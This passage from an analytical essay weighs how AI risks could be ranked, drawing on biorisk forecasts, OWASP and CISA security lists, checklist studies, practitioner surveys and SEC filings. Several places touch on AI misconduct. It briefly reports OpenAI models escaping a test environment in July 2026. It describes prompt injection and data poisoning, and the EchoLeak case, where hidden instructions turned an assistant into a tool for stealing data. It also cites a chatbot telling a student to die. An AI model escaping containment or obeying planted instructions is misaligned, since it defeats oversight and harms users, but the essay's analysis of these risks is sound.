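Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity what such a result would mean for the risk of an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises their answers. The median expert put the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most of the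 experts expected AI to do this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

These estimates allow a risk with no incidents to be compared with one that has many. A 0.3% annual chance of at least 100,000 deaths means at least 300 expected deaths a year, and a 1.5% chance means at least 1,500. The new ability therefore adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year but adds nothing to an incident count.

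The weakest step is the inference from the test score to the epidemic. Answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying one out, and the fivefold increase is only the experts' opinion. The early result may mean that AI improved faster than the experts expected, or that the test was easier than they thought. If the test was easier, passing it should raise the estimate by less.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* deals with this uncertainty by publishing several estimates together. It uses test results to estimate yearly deaths from epidemics that lone attackers might start, and gives the author's range alongside those of six subject experts and five superforecasters, so readers can see how much the estimates depend on who makes them.

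### Near misses

Near misses can also provide evidence before a disaster. Challenger's engineers had safety warnings as well as successful flights, and the warnings were the better guide to the risk. For AI, the escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in July 2026 is stronger evidence about the danger of losing control than several years without incidents would be.

Smaller events can sometimes help estimate how often large ones will happen. In the nuclear data that *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* analysed, 125 events cost more than $10 million. If α is 0.5, about one in 100 of these should cost more than $100 billion, so the expected number of such disasters is 1.25. If α is 0.65, the expected number is 0.3. Fukushima did cost more than $100 billion, but this does not count as a successful prediction, because the estimates of α already include it.

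The method relies on small and large events having similar causes. That may be a reasonable assumption for nuclear plants, where a single curve fits losses of very different sizes, and for cyberattacks, where a small intrusion and a national blackout can begin with the same flaw. But a thousand cases of bad medical advice provide almost no evidence about whether AI could help someone make a virus.

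### Reserved places on a list

Incident data and forecasts are difficult to combine in a single formula. A 1% chance of a million deaths equals 10,000 expected deaths, which could outrank almost every recorded harm, although the 1% might be little more than a guess. If the formula counts only recorded deaths, the same risk scores zero. The ranking would depend mainly on which numbers the publisher chose to include.

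A publisher could instead reserve some places. On a list of ten, seven might go to the failure types with the most recorded harm and three to risks with few or no incidents. Each entry would state what kind of evidence supports it, so that readers do not mistake a forecast for a count. The three kinds of missing harm would qualify in different ways:

- **Rare catastrophes** would need serious near misses, or estimates from both subject experts and independent forecasters.
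- **Slow harms** would need a published statistic, such as employment in the jobs most exposed to AI, that had moved away from its expected path.
- **New abilities** would need a test result above a threshold that the publisher had set in advance.

Deciding how many places to reserve would require judgement, and groups concerned about a particular danger would lobby for a place. A publisher could limit this by saying beforehand what would remove an entry, and by making every reserved place expire after a year unless the evidence still supported it.

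Places on the list should also go to risks that its readers can reduce. One company cannot end competition between AI developers, so competitive dynamics belongs on a list for governments. Williams and colleagues, unlike Saeri and colleagues, asked which measures would work. Their median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

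Bommasani and colleagues propose a blueprint that would set out in advance which policy responses should follow certain conditions, such as an AI model gaining a new ability. A reserved entry could do the same on a smaller scale. The entry for biological misuse, for example, could specify the test score at which developers should strengthen their safeguards and DNA suppliers should start screening orders.

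## Whether short lists change what gets fixed

The third premise is that people act more on a short ranked list than on a comprehensive framework. Software security is a good place to look for evidence, because its engineers have had both kinds of document for almost twenty years. OWASP, a non-profit foundation, has published its Top 10 risks to web applications since 2003 and a full standard for checking their security since 2008. In 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched the catalogue of exploited flaws mentioned earlier.

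These documents differ in more than length:

| | Size | Ranked | Uses records of harm | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | 10 categories | Yes | No, mostly test results | No |
| OWASP verification standard | About 350 requirements | No | No | Only if a contract includes it |
| CISA catalogue | More than 1,200 flaws | No | Yes, observed attacks, including failed ones | On federal civilian agencies |

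None of them is a short list ranked by recorded harm, so none tests the whole proposal. They can still help show whether brevity, ranking, evidence of harm or legal force makes people act.

### Ten risks or 350 requirements

The Application Security Verification Standard lists testable requirements for secure web applications. Josh Grossman, one of the project's main advocates, puts the number at about 280 in Neo4j's *Rags to Reqs*. The current version, 5.0, has approximately 350 in 17 categories, according to Intertek's *OWASP Release Version 5.0 of the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*.

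OWASP calls the Top 10 "primarily an awareness document" and recommends its Application Security Verification Standard for almost everything else. In guidance for the 2021 edition, OWASP accepts the Top 10 for raising awareness and for entry-level training, but calls it the "bare minimum" as a coding standard or code-review checklist. It says companies that sell security-testing tools should use only the verification standard, because no tool can test for everything in the Top 10. For example, a tester has to interview staff to find out whether anyone responds to the warnings in a system's logs.

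Many organisations ignore this advice and, as OWASP acknowledges, have used the Top 10 as a de facto standard since 2003. The Neo4j article describes the full standard as underused by comparison, though it gives no figures. Both documents are free and people seem to prefer the shorter one, which gives some support to the third premise. But an organisation that treats the Top 10 as its standard skips hundreds of checks that OWASP thinks it should make.

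The current edition of OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) combines a survey with test results for more than 2.8 million applications, supplied by security companies and other contributors. OWASP calculated the share of applications that had each weakness at least once, so an application with 4,000 instances counts the same as one with four. It also used average scores for how easily attackers can exploit each weakness and how much damage they can do. None of these figures measures actual losses. A less common weakness can rank higher than a more common one. Security misconfiguration affected 3.00% of applications on average and ranks second, while cryptographic failures affected 3.80% and rank fourth.

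Data decided eight of the ten places on OWASP's list. Practitioners chose the other two in a survey answered by 221 security experts, according to longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*. OWASP explains that test data describe the past, because it can take years to develop a reliable test for a new weakness and run it on many applications. Respondents voted logging and alerting failures onto the list. They also overwhelmingly named software supply-chain failures, such as compromised components from another company, as a top concern, and these rank third even though they had the fewest occurrences in the data. OWASP therefore already does something like reserving places for risks that the records miss, but it relies on votes and does not require a near miss or a test result.

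### Attention to famous flaws

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether developers notice a well-known flaw more readily than an obscure one of the same kind. The researchers asked 146 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review new code for managing employees' holidays. The participants did not know the study was about security.

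Both versions of the program failed to check what users entered. The version given to 80 participants allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary data. The version given to the other 66 accepted any whole number, so a user could gain something by entering a negative one.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 66 |
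| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after a warning | 13 more | 7 more |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Developers found SQL injection about three times as often as the unchecked number. The paper reports that they were seven times more likely to find it, but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds were 52 to 28 for SQL injection and 14 to 52 for the unchecked number, and dividing the first by the second gives 6.9.

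The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, and the two groups found it at similar rates, so lack of effort does not explain the gap. The warning told participants that the code contained a vulnerability but not what kind. It helped nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection to find it, because they had the knowledge and needed a reminder to use it. Most of those whose code had the unchecked number still could not find it after the warning.

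One participant said that SQL injection "is still very high on the OWASP Top 10 list" and so came to mind at every database query, which is the effect a short list is meant to have. But the experiment varied how recognisable the attack was, so it did not test the effect of being on a list. SQL injection also appears in textbooks and popular culture, so the Top 10 explains only part of why it is well known.

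Sahin, Ünlü and colleagues found in *Measuring Developers’ Web Security Awareness from Attack and Defense Perspectives* that developers thought mainly of a few attacks, such as SQL injection and cross-site scripting, and overlooked much else an attacker could do. Injection had by then dropped to third place in the Top 10, behind broken access control, which lets users see or do things they should not. Only 21 people took the survey, but the study suggests that developers' attention depends more on how well known an attack is than on its rank. Moving a type of AI failure from third place to first might change little if people still find it hard to picture.

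A well-known problem can also draw attention away from others. When participants in the experiment by Braz and colleagues explained why they had missed the unchecked number, eight of the explanations were that they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. They may have stopped looking once they had found one problem. Someone who checks an AI system against a list of ten failures could likewise find one and overlook an unlisted failure that matters more.

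### Do shorter checklists work better?

A later experiment came closer to testing length. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) divided 150 participants into four groups and gave them code with two planted flaws. They gave one group no special instructions and asked the other three to look for security problems. Of those three, one had no checklist, one had a checklist derived from OWASP's guide to code review, and one had a shorter checklist tailored to the code and its flaws.

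Asking people to look for security problems made them eight times as likely to find the flaws, by the researchers' measure. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve on the request alone, even though the shorter of the two covered exactly the flaws in the code. The experiment averaged fewer than 40 people per group, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It also gave checklists only to people who were already looking for security problems, whereas a published list may be most useful for prompting people to start looking.

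Braz and colleagues also cite a more favourable study by Smarjov, in which outside hackers were 2.92 times as likely to find a new vulnerability if developers had not followed OWASP's checklist. Teams that follow checklists probably take more care in other ways too, so the checklist may explain only part of the difference.

Medicine has much larger studies of short documents. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity, which the surgical team goes through at three points in an operation. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared 3,733 patients before eight hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 patients afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, so other changes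 at the hospitals could have contributed.

Ontario later encouraged all its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 100,000 procedures at 101 hospitals before adoption with a similar number afterwards. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The data were compatible with a fall of up to 20% in the odds of death, but not with a fall close to the halving in the earlier study.

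Ontario started with a lower death rate, so it had less room to improve. The way hospitals introduced the checklist may also have mattered. The eight hospitals took part in a research project that trained their staff, while Ontario's adopted checklists under a province-wide policy, and a team can tick all 19 boxes without having the conversations the checklist calls for. A short list does not reliably change results. Neither study compared a short checklist with a long one, and the items were not in order of importance, so the studies provide no evidence about the effect of ranking.

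### Frameworks that people know but do not adopt

Comprehensive documents have adoption problems too. Wee, Kudriavtseva and Gadyatskaya (2024), in *I have heard of it*, surveyed 37 people who worked on software projects and interviewed eight. They asked about secure development frameworks, which set out security work for every stage of a project, from design to retirement. All but four of the 37 knew at least one established framework, but 21 said their projects used a custom one.

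The most common activities in the custom frameworks were design review, code review and security risk assessment, the same as in the whole sample, so they may have kept some of the contents of the established frameworks. An organisation can use parts of a comprehensive framework without adopting it, and a count of formal adoptions would miss this influence.

Respondents most often said they chose a framework because it was comprehensive enough for the size of their project. Other common reasons were that it fit the way they already worked and was easy to understand. They did not choose a framework just because it was short. They seem to have wanted enough coverage without unnecessary work, and a list of ten risks might not have given them that.

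These results come from a small sample that the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts. Most respondents worked for large organisations, and those who named a country were mainly in Singapore and the Netherlands. The survey also relied on respondents' accounts of their own projects. Although 22 of the 37 said their projects fully or strictly enforced the security process, Wee and colleagues cite earlier research in which organisations often reported using security practices but spent little time on them.

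### The catalogue of exploited flaws

Studies of attention and adoption do not show whether anyone repairs more flaws. The best evidence on repairs comes from CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, because researchers can scan the internet to see how long flaws go unrepaired.

CISA created the catalogue because organisations cannot repair everything at once. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) cites research at hundreds of companies, which repaired an average of about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month. A list therefore mainly affects which flaws they repair first. As Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, explain, CISA adds a flaw only if it meets three conditions:

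- It has an official identification number.
- Credible evidence shows that attackers have exploited it or are trying to.
- A patch or another effective remedy exists.

The catalogue shares some weaknesses with AI incident databases. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) points out that the catalogue records flaws only after attackers have exploited them and may miss targeted attacks that never become public.

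Edwards (2024) wrote *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* for Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings. Bitsight scanned internet-facing systems at more than a million organisations for about a fifth of the flaws in the catalogue. Organisations took a median of 175 days to repair these flaws and 621 days to repair flaws outside the catalogue.

Part of this gap comes from severity. Nearly 60% of the catalogued flaws in the sample were critical, compared with 30% of the others, and organisations repair critical flaws faster whether or not they are catalogued. Among critical flaws alone, organisations repaired catalogued ones 2.6 times as fast as the others. They repaired catalogued high-severity flaws 1.8 times as fast, and there was almost no difference for medium-severity flaws.

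The result for medium flaws suggests that listing a flaw in the catalogue is not enough to make people act. Many security teams may sort flaws by severity score first and use the catalogue only to choose among the worst. A ranking of AI failures could have the same problem, because a company that already considers a type of failure minor may not change its mind even if the incident count is high.

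### Nine days or 446

CISA's own figures show a much smaller gap. Goldstein and colleagues report a mean repair time nine days shorter for catalogued flaws than for others, while Edwards found medians that differ by 446 days.

The two sources measured different systems. Edwards could see only internet-facing ones, and CISA's gap was also larger for these, at 36 days. The organisations probably differed too. Many organisations in Bitsight's data leave flaws open for years. CISA does not state whose systems its average covers, but it monitors federal agencies and organisations that sign up for its scans, and these may repair ordinary flaws fairly quickly. That would limit the gap, because an agency that repairs an ordinary flaw in 30 days cannot repair a catalogued one more than 30 days faster.

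The choice of statistic can also make a large difference. Suppose organisations repair 80 of 100 catalogued flaws after 20 days and 40 of 100 ordinary flaws after 30 days, and leave the rest open for years. The mean time for completed repairs differs by only ten days, but the time to repair half of all flaws is 20 days for the catalogued ones and years for the ordinary ones. Edwards used a method that accounts for open flaws. CISA does not describe its calculation, but if it averaged only completed repairs, that could explain much of the disagreement.

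### What else could explain faster repairs

Neither comparison isolates the catalogue's effect, because CISA does not choose flaws at random. Every flaw in the catalogue has a remedy, but some of the others may not. Software companies also warn about flaws that attackers are using, and the press covers them, so organisations might have repaired these flaws quickly without the catalogue.

Edwards found that organisations repaired catalogued flaws used in ransomware attacks 2.5 times as fast, on average, as other catalogued flaws with similar deadlines. CISA did not publish its ransomware labels until October 2023, so much of the difference probably reflects the attacks themselves, or news of them, rather than the labels. Evidence of harm seems to make organisations act, but they can get that evidence without an official list.

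The comparison can also exaggerate the benefit if organisations repair catalogued flaws by postponing others. If a company that can make 155 repairs a month moves five catalogued flaws to the front of the queue, the delay to the rest is trivial. If it moves 100, the other flaws will stay open noticeably longer, and the gap between the two groups will widen partly because ordinary repairs have slowed down. This was probably a minor problem for most organisations in 2023. Among those with at least one catalogued flaw that Bitsight could detect, only about a quarter had more than five.

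A better test would follow the same flaws over time. If repairs sped up immediately after CISA added a flaw to the catalogue, and not after the first news of attacks, the listing probably caused the change.

### What a legal duty adds

The catalogue came with a directive that set deadlines for federal civilian agencies, but other organisations could treat the dates as advice. Overall, organisations fixed only about 40% of catalogued flaws on time, according to Edwards.

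On average, federal agencies repaired 63% more flaws by the deadline than other organisations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies met 53.6% of the deadlines, compared with 34.2% for other organisations. Both groups could see the same list and the same evidence of attacks, so this comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of a legal duty.

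Goldstein and colleagues report a similar pattern. The share of catalogued flaws that stayed exposed for at least 45 days fell by 72% at federal agencies, and by 31% at state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure that used CISA's scanning service. The smaller fall suggests that a list can help even without a legal duty, although these organisations had volunteered for scans and might have improved anyway. The federal agencies also had a dashboard that showed their open catalogued flaws, so the effect of the duty itself is less certain.

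Agencies had to report their progress, but the directive did not penalise those that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek. That may be one reason agencies still missed nearly half of the one-week deadlines for critical flaws.

Regulation also seems to affect comprehensive frameworks. Wee and colleagues found that new laws and government rules prompted most of the recent changes to the frameworks their respondents used. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) found that regulated sectors such as healthcare and telecommunications repaired critical flaws faster. It attributes this to regulation but did not test that explanation. If legal duties are this influential, AI developers may follow a long, legally required standard before a short, voluntary list.

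### When the list grew too long

The catalogue held more than 1,200 flaws by March 2026, according to *KEVGraph* (2026). CISA added more than 225 in 2025, by Bitdefender's count. CyberScoop reports that the 13,000 organisations in a Verizon study fully repaired 26% of catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days.

By the time the catalogue passed 1,000 flaws, organisations had often asked Goldstein and colleagues which to repair first. They answered that the order depends on the system each flaw is in. A flaw is much more urgent in a public web server that gives access to customer accounts than in an internal system that holds the cafeteria menu.

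In June 2026 CISA (2026) put this approach into a new rule, Binding Operational Directive 26-04. The old rule had not been completely uniform. Its deadlines were mostly two or three weeks and occasionally a few days, as runZero, a security company, explains in an article co-written by a former CISA section chief. But agencies could not easily tell why one flaw was more urgent than another. Under the new rule, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline depends on four questions:

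1. Can people outside the agency reach the system?
2. Is the flaw in the catalogue?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the system?

For the most dangerous combinations, agencies have three days to repair the flaw and must also check whether attackers have already broken in. Other deadlines are as long as 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The least urgent flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade.

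CISA gives two main reasons for the change. The first is that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks, and agencies can respond faster to the worst flaws if they postpone the rest. The second is that too many new flaws are being disclosed to patch them all at the same speed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*.

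Being in the catalogue still makes a flaw more urgent, but it no longer determines the deadline. OWASP avoids the same problem by keeping its list to ten categories, merging or dropping some to make room for others. In 2025, for example, it merged server-side request forgery into broken access control. CISA cannot cap its catalogue, because an exploited flaw does not become safe when attackers discover another one. A ranking of AI failure types is more like OWASP's Top 10, since it covers categories and can stay short however many incidents occur.

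Under the new directive, CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every numbered flaw, and each agency answers the first for its own systems. AI rankings could divide the work the same way. The publisher would supply the frequency and severity of each failure type, and companies would judge how relevant it is to them. For example, a company without a chatbot has little reason to start with chatbot failures, even if they rank first.

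This relies on companies judging their own risk honestly and competently. Denis Calderone, a security executive, asked in Infosecurity Magazine who would make sure that agencies do real assessments rather than just tick boxes, especially after deep cuts at CISA. runZero also expects disputes over what counts as publicly exposed. The new deadlines become fully binding only around 7 December 2026, so it is too early to know whether they speed up repairs.

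### The missing test of ranking

No study described here isolates the effect of ranking. The Top 10 is ranked, but the best-known flaws on it are also famous for other reasons. The catalogue and the surgical checklist are not ordered by importance. The new directive sets an order of urgency, but that order is legally binding.

The publisher of an AI ranking could run the missing test by sending the same ten failure types to two randomly chosen groups of companies, ranked by recorded harm for one group and in alphabetical order for the other. A third group could receive the ranking without the incident data, and a fourth the full MIT taxonomy. After a year, the publisher would check which failures each group had worked on. Companies might exaggerate their efforts in a survey, so changes to their products, tests and budgets would be better evidence.

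## What AI practitioners do with lists, frameworks and incident data

Companies that build or deploy AI can choose between short lists and comprehensive frameworks. OWASP publishes two lists of ten security risks, and MIT ranks 24 broader risks. The frameworks include one from NIST, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Surveys give some idea of how many organisations say these documents influence them, but there is much less evidence of what those organisations have changed as a result.

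### How the short lists set their order

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). In earlier editions, practitioners' judgement alone decided the order. For the August 2026 edition, the project also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to ReversingLabs, a security company. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes still count for three quarters of the ranking and incidents for one quarter, because the project's leaders did not want a single noisy year of data to override the voters.

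Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the new order:

| Place in 2026 | Risk | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection (input that makes a model behave in ways its developers did not intend) | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency (more functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs) | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
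| 6 | Unbounded consumption (use without limits on volume or cost) | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (revealing instructions and other text that users should not see) | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in how a system stores and retrieves text) | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling (passing a model's output to other software without checking it) | 5 |

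The votes and the incident data agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. They differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the votes and near the top in the incident data. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

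OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to security teams fighting the attacks so hard that few successful ones reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the voters had overestimated the risk. Figures on how many attacks companies block would help show which explanation is right. The way incidents are classified may also lower the count. If an attacker uses prompt injection to steal customer records, a classifier could reasonably file the incident under sensitive information disclosure.

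The weight given to votes largely determines which of these two risks ranks higher. Suppose prompt injection ranks first and misinformation ninth in the vote, while prompt injection ranks 11th and misinformation second in the incident data. (These ranks are invented, but they fit OWASP's description.) With OWASP's weights of 75% for votes and 25% for incident data, the average rank is 3.5 for prompt injection (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11) and 7.25 for misinformation, so prompt injection ranks higher. With equal weights, the averages are 6 and 5.5, and misinformation ranks higher, as it does whenever votes count for less than about 53%.

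OWASP's incident data are also weaker evidence of harm than the name suggests, because 6,297 of the 6,639 records came from vulnerability databases. Like the data behind the CWE Top 25, many of the records describe something closer to a hazard than an incident.

OWASP's second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, covers AI systems that plan and act with some independence. It was published in December 2025 with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. OWASP (2025) says a review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated it. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) illustrates six of the ten entries with named cases, such as EchoLeak, in which hidden instructions turned an AI assistant into a tool for stealing data. The other four, including cascading failures, have no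 named case. Neither announcement mentions using incident counts to rank the entries.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents the results of the Delphi study, so its order is based on expert judgement. A second page, MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, ranks risks by how much they concern the experts. Readers can also look up their own industry. The experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to privacy loss, discrimination and overreliance on AI, so the pharmacy chain might start with those three, although none of them was in the top five overall.

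### How the frameworks differ

ISO/IEC 42001 is the first international standard for AI management systems, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from the Estonian standards body EVS. The standard sets requirements for how an organisation governs its AI, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. The EU code is voluntary, like NIST's framework, and sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act.

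Under the EU code, providers of the most capable models should keep collecting and analysing data after release, and the AI Act requires much the same for high-risk systems. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither text specifies a method for the analysis. A provider could therefore gather a lot of data and still have no agreed way to decide which failures matter most.

Practitioners can also use a short list and a framework together. The 2026 LLM list has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other documents, including the NIST framework. The pharmacy chain could pick misinformation from the list, then use the appendix to find the parts of NIST's guidance that cover it.

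### Awareness, claimed use and certification

OWASP (2026) reports that people downloaded its new LLM list more than 10,000 times in the first 48 hours and that the project has over 30,000 members on LinkedIn. These figures are evidence of awareness, but they don't measure how many people use the list. Some of the downloads probably came from journalists and security vendors, and someone who downloads a list may never read it.

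The best figures on the frameworks concern claimed influence. In a survey reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 3 Responsible AI* (2026), 36% of respondents named ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on their responsible AI practices in 2025, and 33% named the NIST framework. More respondents (60%, down from 65% the year before) named GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which is binding but not specifically about AI. The greater reported influence of a binding law fits the evidence from software security, where federal agencies with a legal duty to repair listed flaws met more deadlines than other organisations.

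The share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in the same survey. The main obstacles were gaps in knowledge (59%), budget constraints (48%) and regulatory uncertainty (41%). A short list could help with gaps in knowledge because it takes little time to read, and it could help a company spend a small budget well. It would do little about regulatory uncertainty.

Companies may also overestimate how well they govern AI. Schellman's *The State of AI Governance 2026* (2026) surveyed 525 American professionals at companies with at least 500 employees. It found that:

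- 74% thought their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit
- 57% had a formal AI governance policy
- 44% had procedures for responding to AI incidents
- 27% called their governance programme fully mature

At least 17% of respondents must have expected to pass an audit without a formal policy, even if every organisation that had one expected to pass. By the same reasoning, at least 30% expected to pass without procedures for AI incidents. Schellman sells audits and certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, so it benefits from showing that companies are unprepared. Its headline claim that only 27% are ready for an audit is too strong, since a company can pass without a fully mature programme.

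The best-governed companies could also have more incidents than the rest, because they are more likely to use AI agents. In the same survey, 78% of organisations with mature governance had agents in production, compared with 22% of those whose programmes were still developing. Companies may build governance because they plan to use agents, or good governance may give them the confidence to do so.

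Certification is stronger evidence than a survey answer because an auditor has checked something, but totals for ISO/IEC 42001 are hard to find. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security, but gives no figure for ISO/IEC 42001. Some organisations already had the newer certificate by then, including AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which announced its certificate in November 2024 and passed a follow-up audit a year later with no findings. The certificate covers four named services, so it is not evidence about the company's other AI products.

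Companies seek certification partly for commercial reasons. When KPMG Canada (2026) announced its certificate, a partner said that boards and regulators increasingly ask who is accountable for AI. He added that the firm had gained experience it could share with clients facing the same questions. Using a short list gives a company no comparable proof to show customers. A company might therefore spend more on the standard even if its engineers find the list more useful.

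None of these figures shows that a company's AI now fails less often or does less harm. They also do not compare teams that work from a short list with teams that work from a full framework, so they cannot show which type of document has more effect.

Reports of changed practice are mostly anecdotal. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that Microsoft and NVIDIA have cited OWASP's earlier guides to agent security, and that GoDaddy has put OWASP's proposed naming system for agents into production. GoDaddy did change a product, but in response to a technical proposal rather than a ranked list of risks. OWASP's Top 10 for agents had only just been published.

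### What practitioners say they want

Mengesha and colleagues asked practitioners about incident data. Between January and April 2026, they consulted 42 people who work on AI risk and safety, 31 by video interview and 11 in writing. They then surveyed 44 people, 29 of whom had also taken part in the consultation.

Of the 44 respondents, 42 said they would use a dashboard of results if they could trust it. To trust it, respondents wanted a transparent method, clear rules on what counts as an incident, open acknowledgement of reporting bias, and consistency over time. Thirty-five said they would have time to answer a monitoring question with the researchers' method, even after being told that it takes one to two hours.

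These are stated intentions from people with a professional interest in the subject. It is easy to promise to use a free dashboard that does not exist yet, and most of the respondents had a reason to be encouraging because they had already discussed the project with its designers.

The survey gives a less clear picture of whether practitioners need help setting priorities. Respondents rated how hard it was to know which AI harms have the greatest impact, on a scale from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy):

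| Group | Hard (1 or 2) | Neutral (3) | Easy (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry (19) | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Research (14) | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Policy and civil society (11) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| All (44) | 13 | 13 | 18 |

More respondents found it easy than hard, and those from the companies that would have to act on a ranking were the most confident. But 18 of the 19 industry respondents said that better methods for estimating severity were needed, including at least nine who also called it easy. Some may have misread the scale, since the question asked "how hard" and a high number meant easy.

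The answers could also be consistent, because a risk manager at a bank may feel sure that fraud is the biggest problem and still have no figures to show the board. Interviewees in financial services said trend data would strengthen the case for security reviews and spending on governance. Consultants also wanted help justifying such spending. A ranking would be most useful to these people for persuading whoever controls the budget.

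The practitioners interviewed relied on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches, and some compliance teams depended on links that colleagues happened to share. The two interviewees from healthcare noted that existing frameworks describe risks but do not rank them by how common they are or whether they are growing.

Other interviewees had little use for incident data. Some worked on threat modelling or safety testing, where their work depends on the next model's abilities and release date. Others already organised their work around existing frameworks, policies and controls, so tracking incidents was secondary. This is some evidence that a comprehensive framework can keep people from using a ranking, because employees who must complete a set of controls may have little freedom to start with the most harmful failure.

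Apart from the project's own aims, interviewees most often asked for more incident data and for ways to filter and sort it. Their fields differed so much that they did not share a vocabulary for types of incident. A bank and a hospital would want different top-ten lists, so a ranking that readers can filter by industry might be more useful than a single list.

### What companies disclosed after incidents

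Public filings show what companies did, at least on paper. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used them to test whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of AI harm they later caused, and whether they changed their warnings afterwards.

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. They can be liable if they mislead investors. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

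The study had three main steps:

1. The researchers merged records from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. A language model assigned each one to an MIT subdomain and identified the organisations that had provided or deployed the system.
2. The model applied the same subdomains to passages about AI in the filings of 328 companies.
3. For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident began, and whether it did so in its next filing.

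They could make both checks for 1,901 incidents:

| | Risk type disclosed before | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed afterwards** | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| **Not disclosed afterwards** | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed that type of risk in its filings. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings did not mention that type of risk before or after the incident.

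Incidents rarely changed what companies disclosed about their risks. Only 23 of the 1,901 (about 1%) led to a revision that referred to the product, technology or harm involved. After a fatal crash, for example, Tesla revised its disclosure in July 2022 to mention its Full Self-Driving feature by name. In most of the 845 cases where the company had already disclosed the risk, it left the passage unchanged or made edits that added nothing about the risk.

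Even the 99 later disclosures may not have been responses to the incidents, because nearly two thirds of those incidents began in 2023 or 2024, when Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were adding many AI risks to their filings.

### Who pays for the harm

The filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms. These are disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and the concentration of power. The gap also appeared within individual companies. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the risk type in advance for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms.

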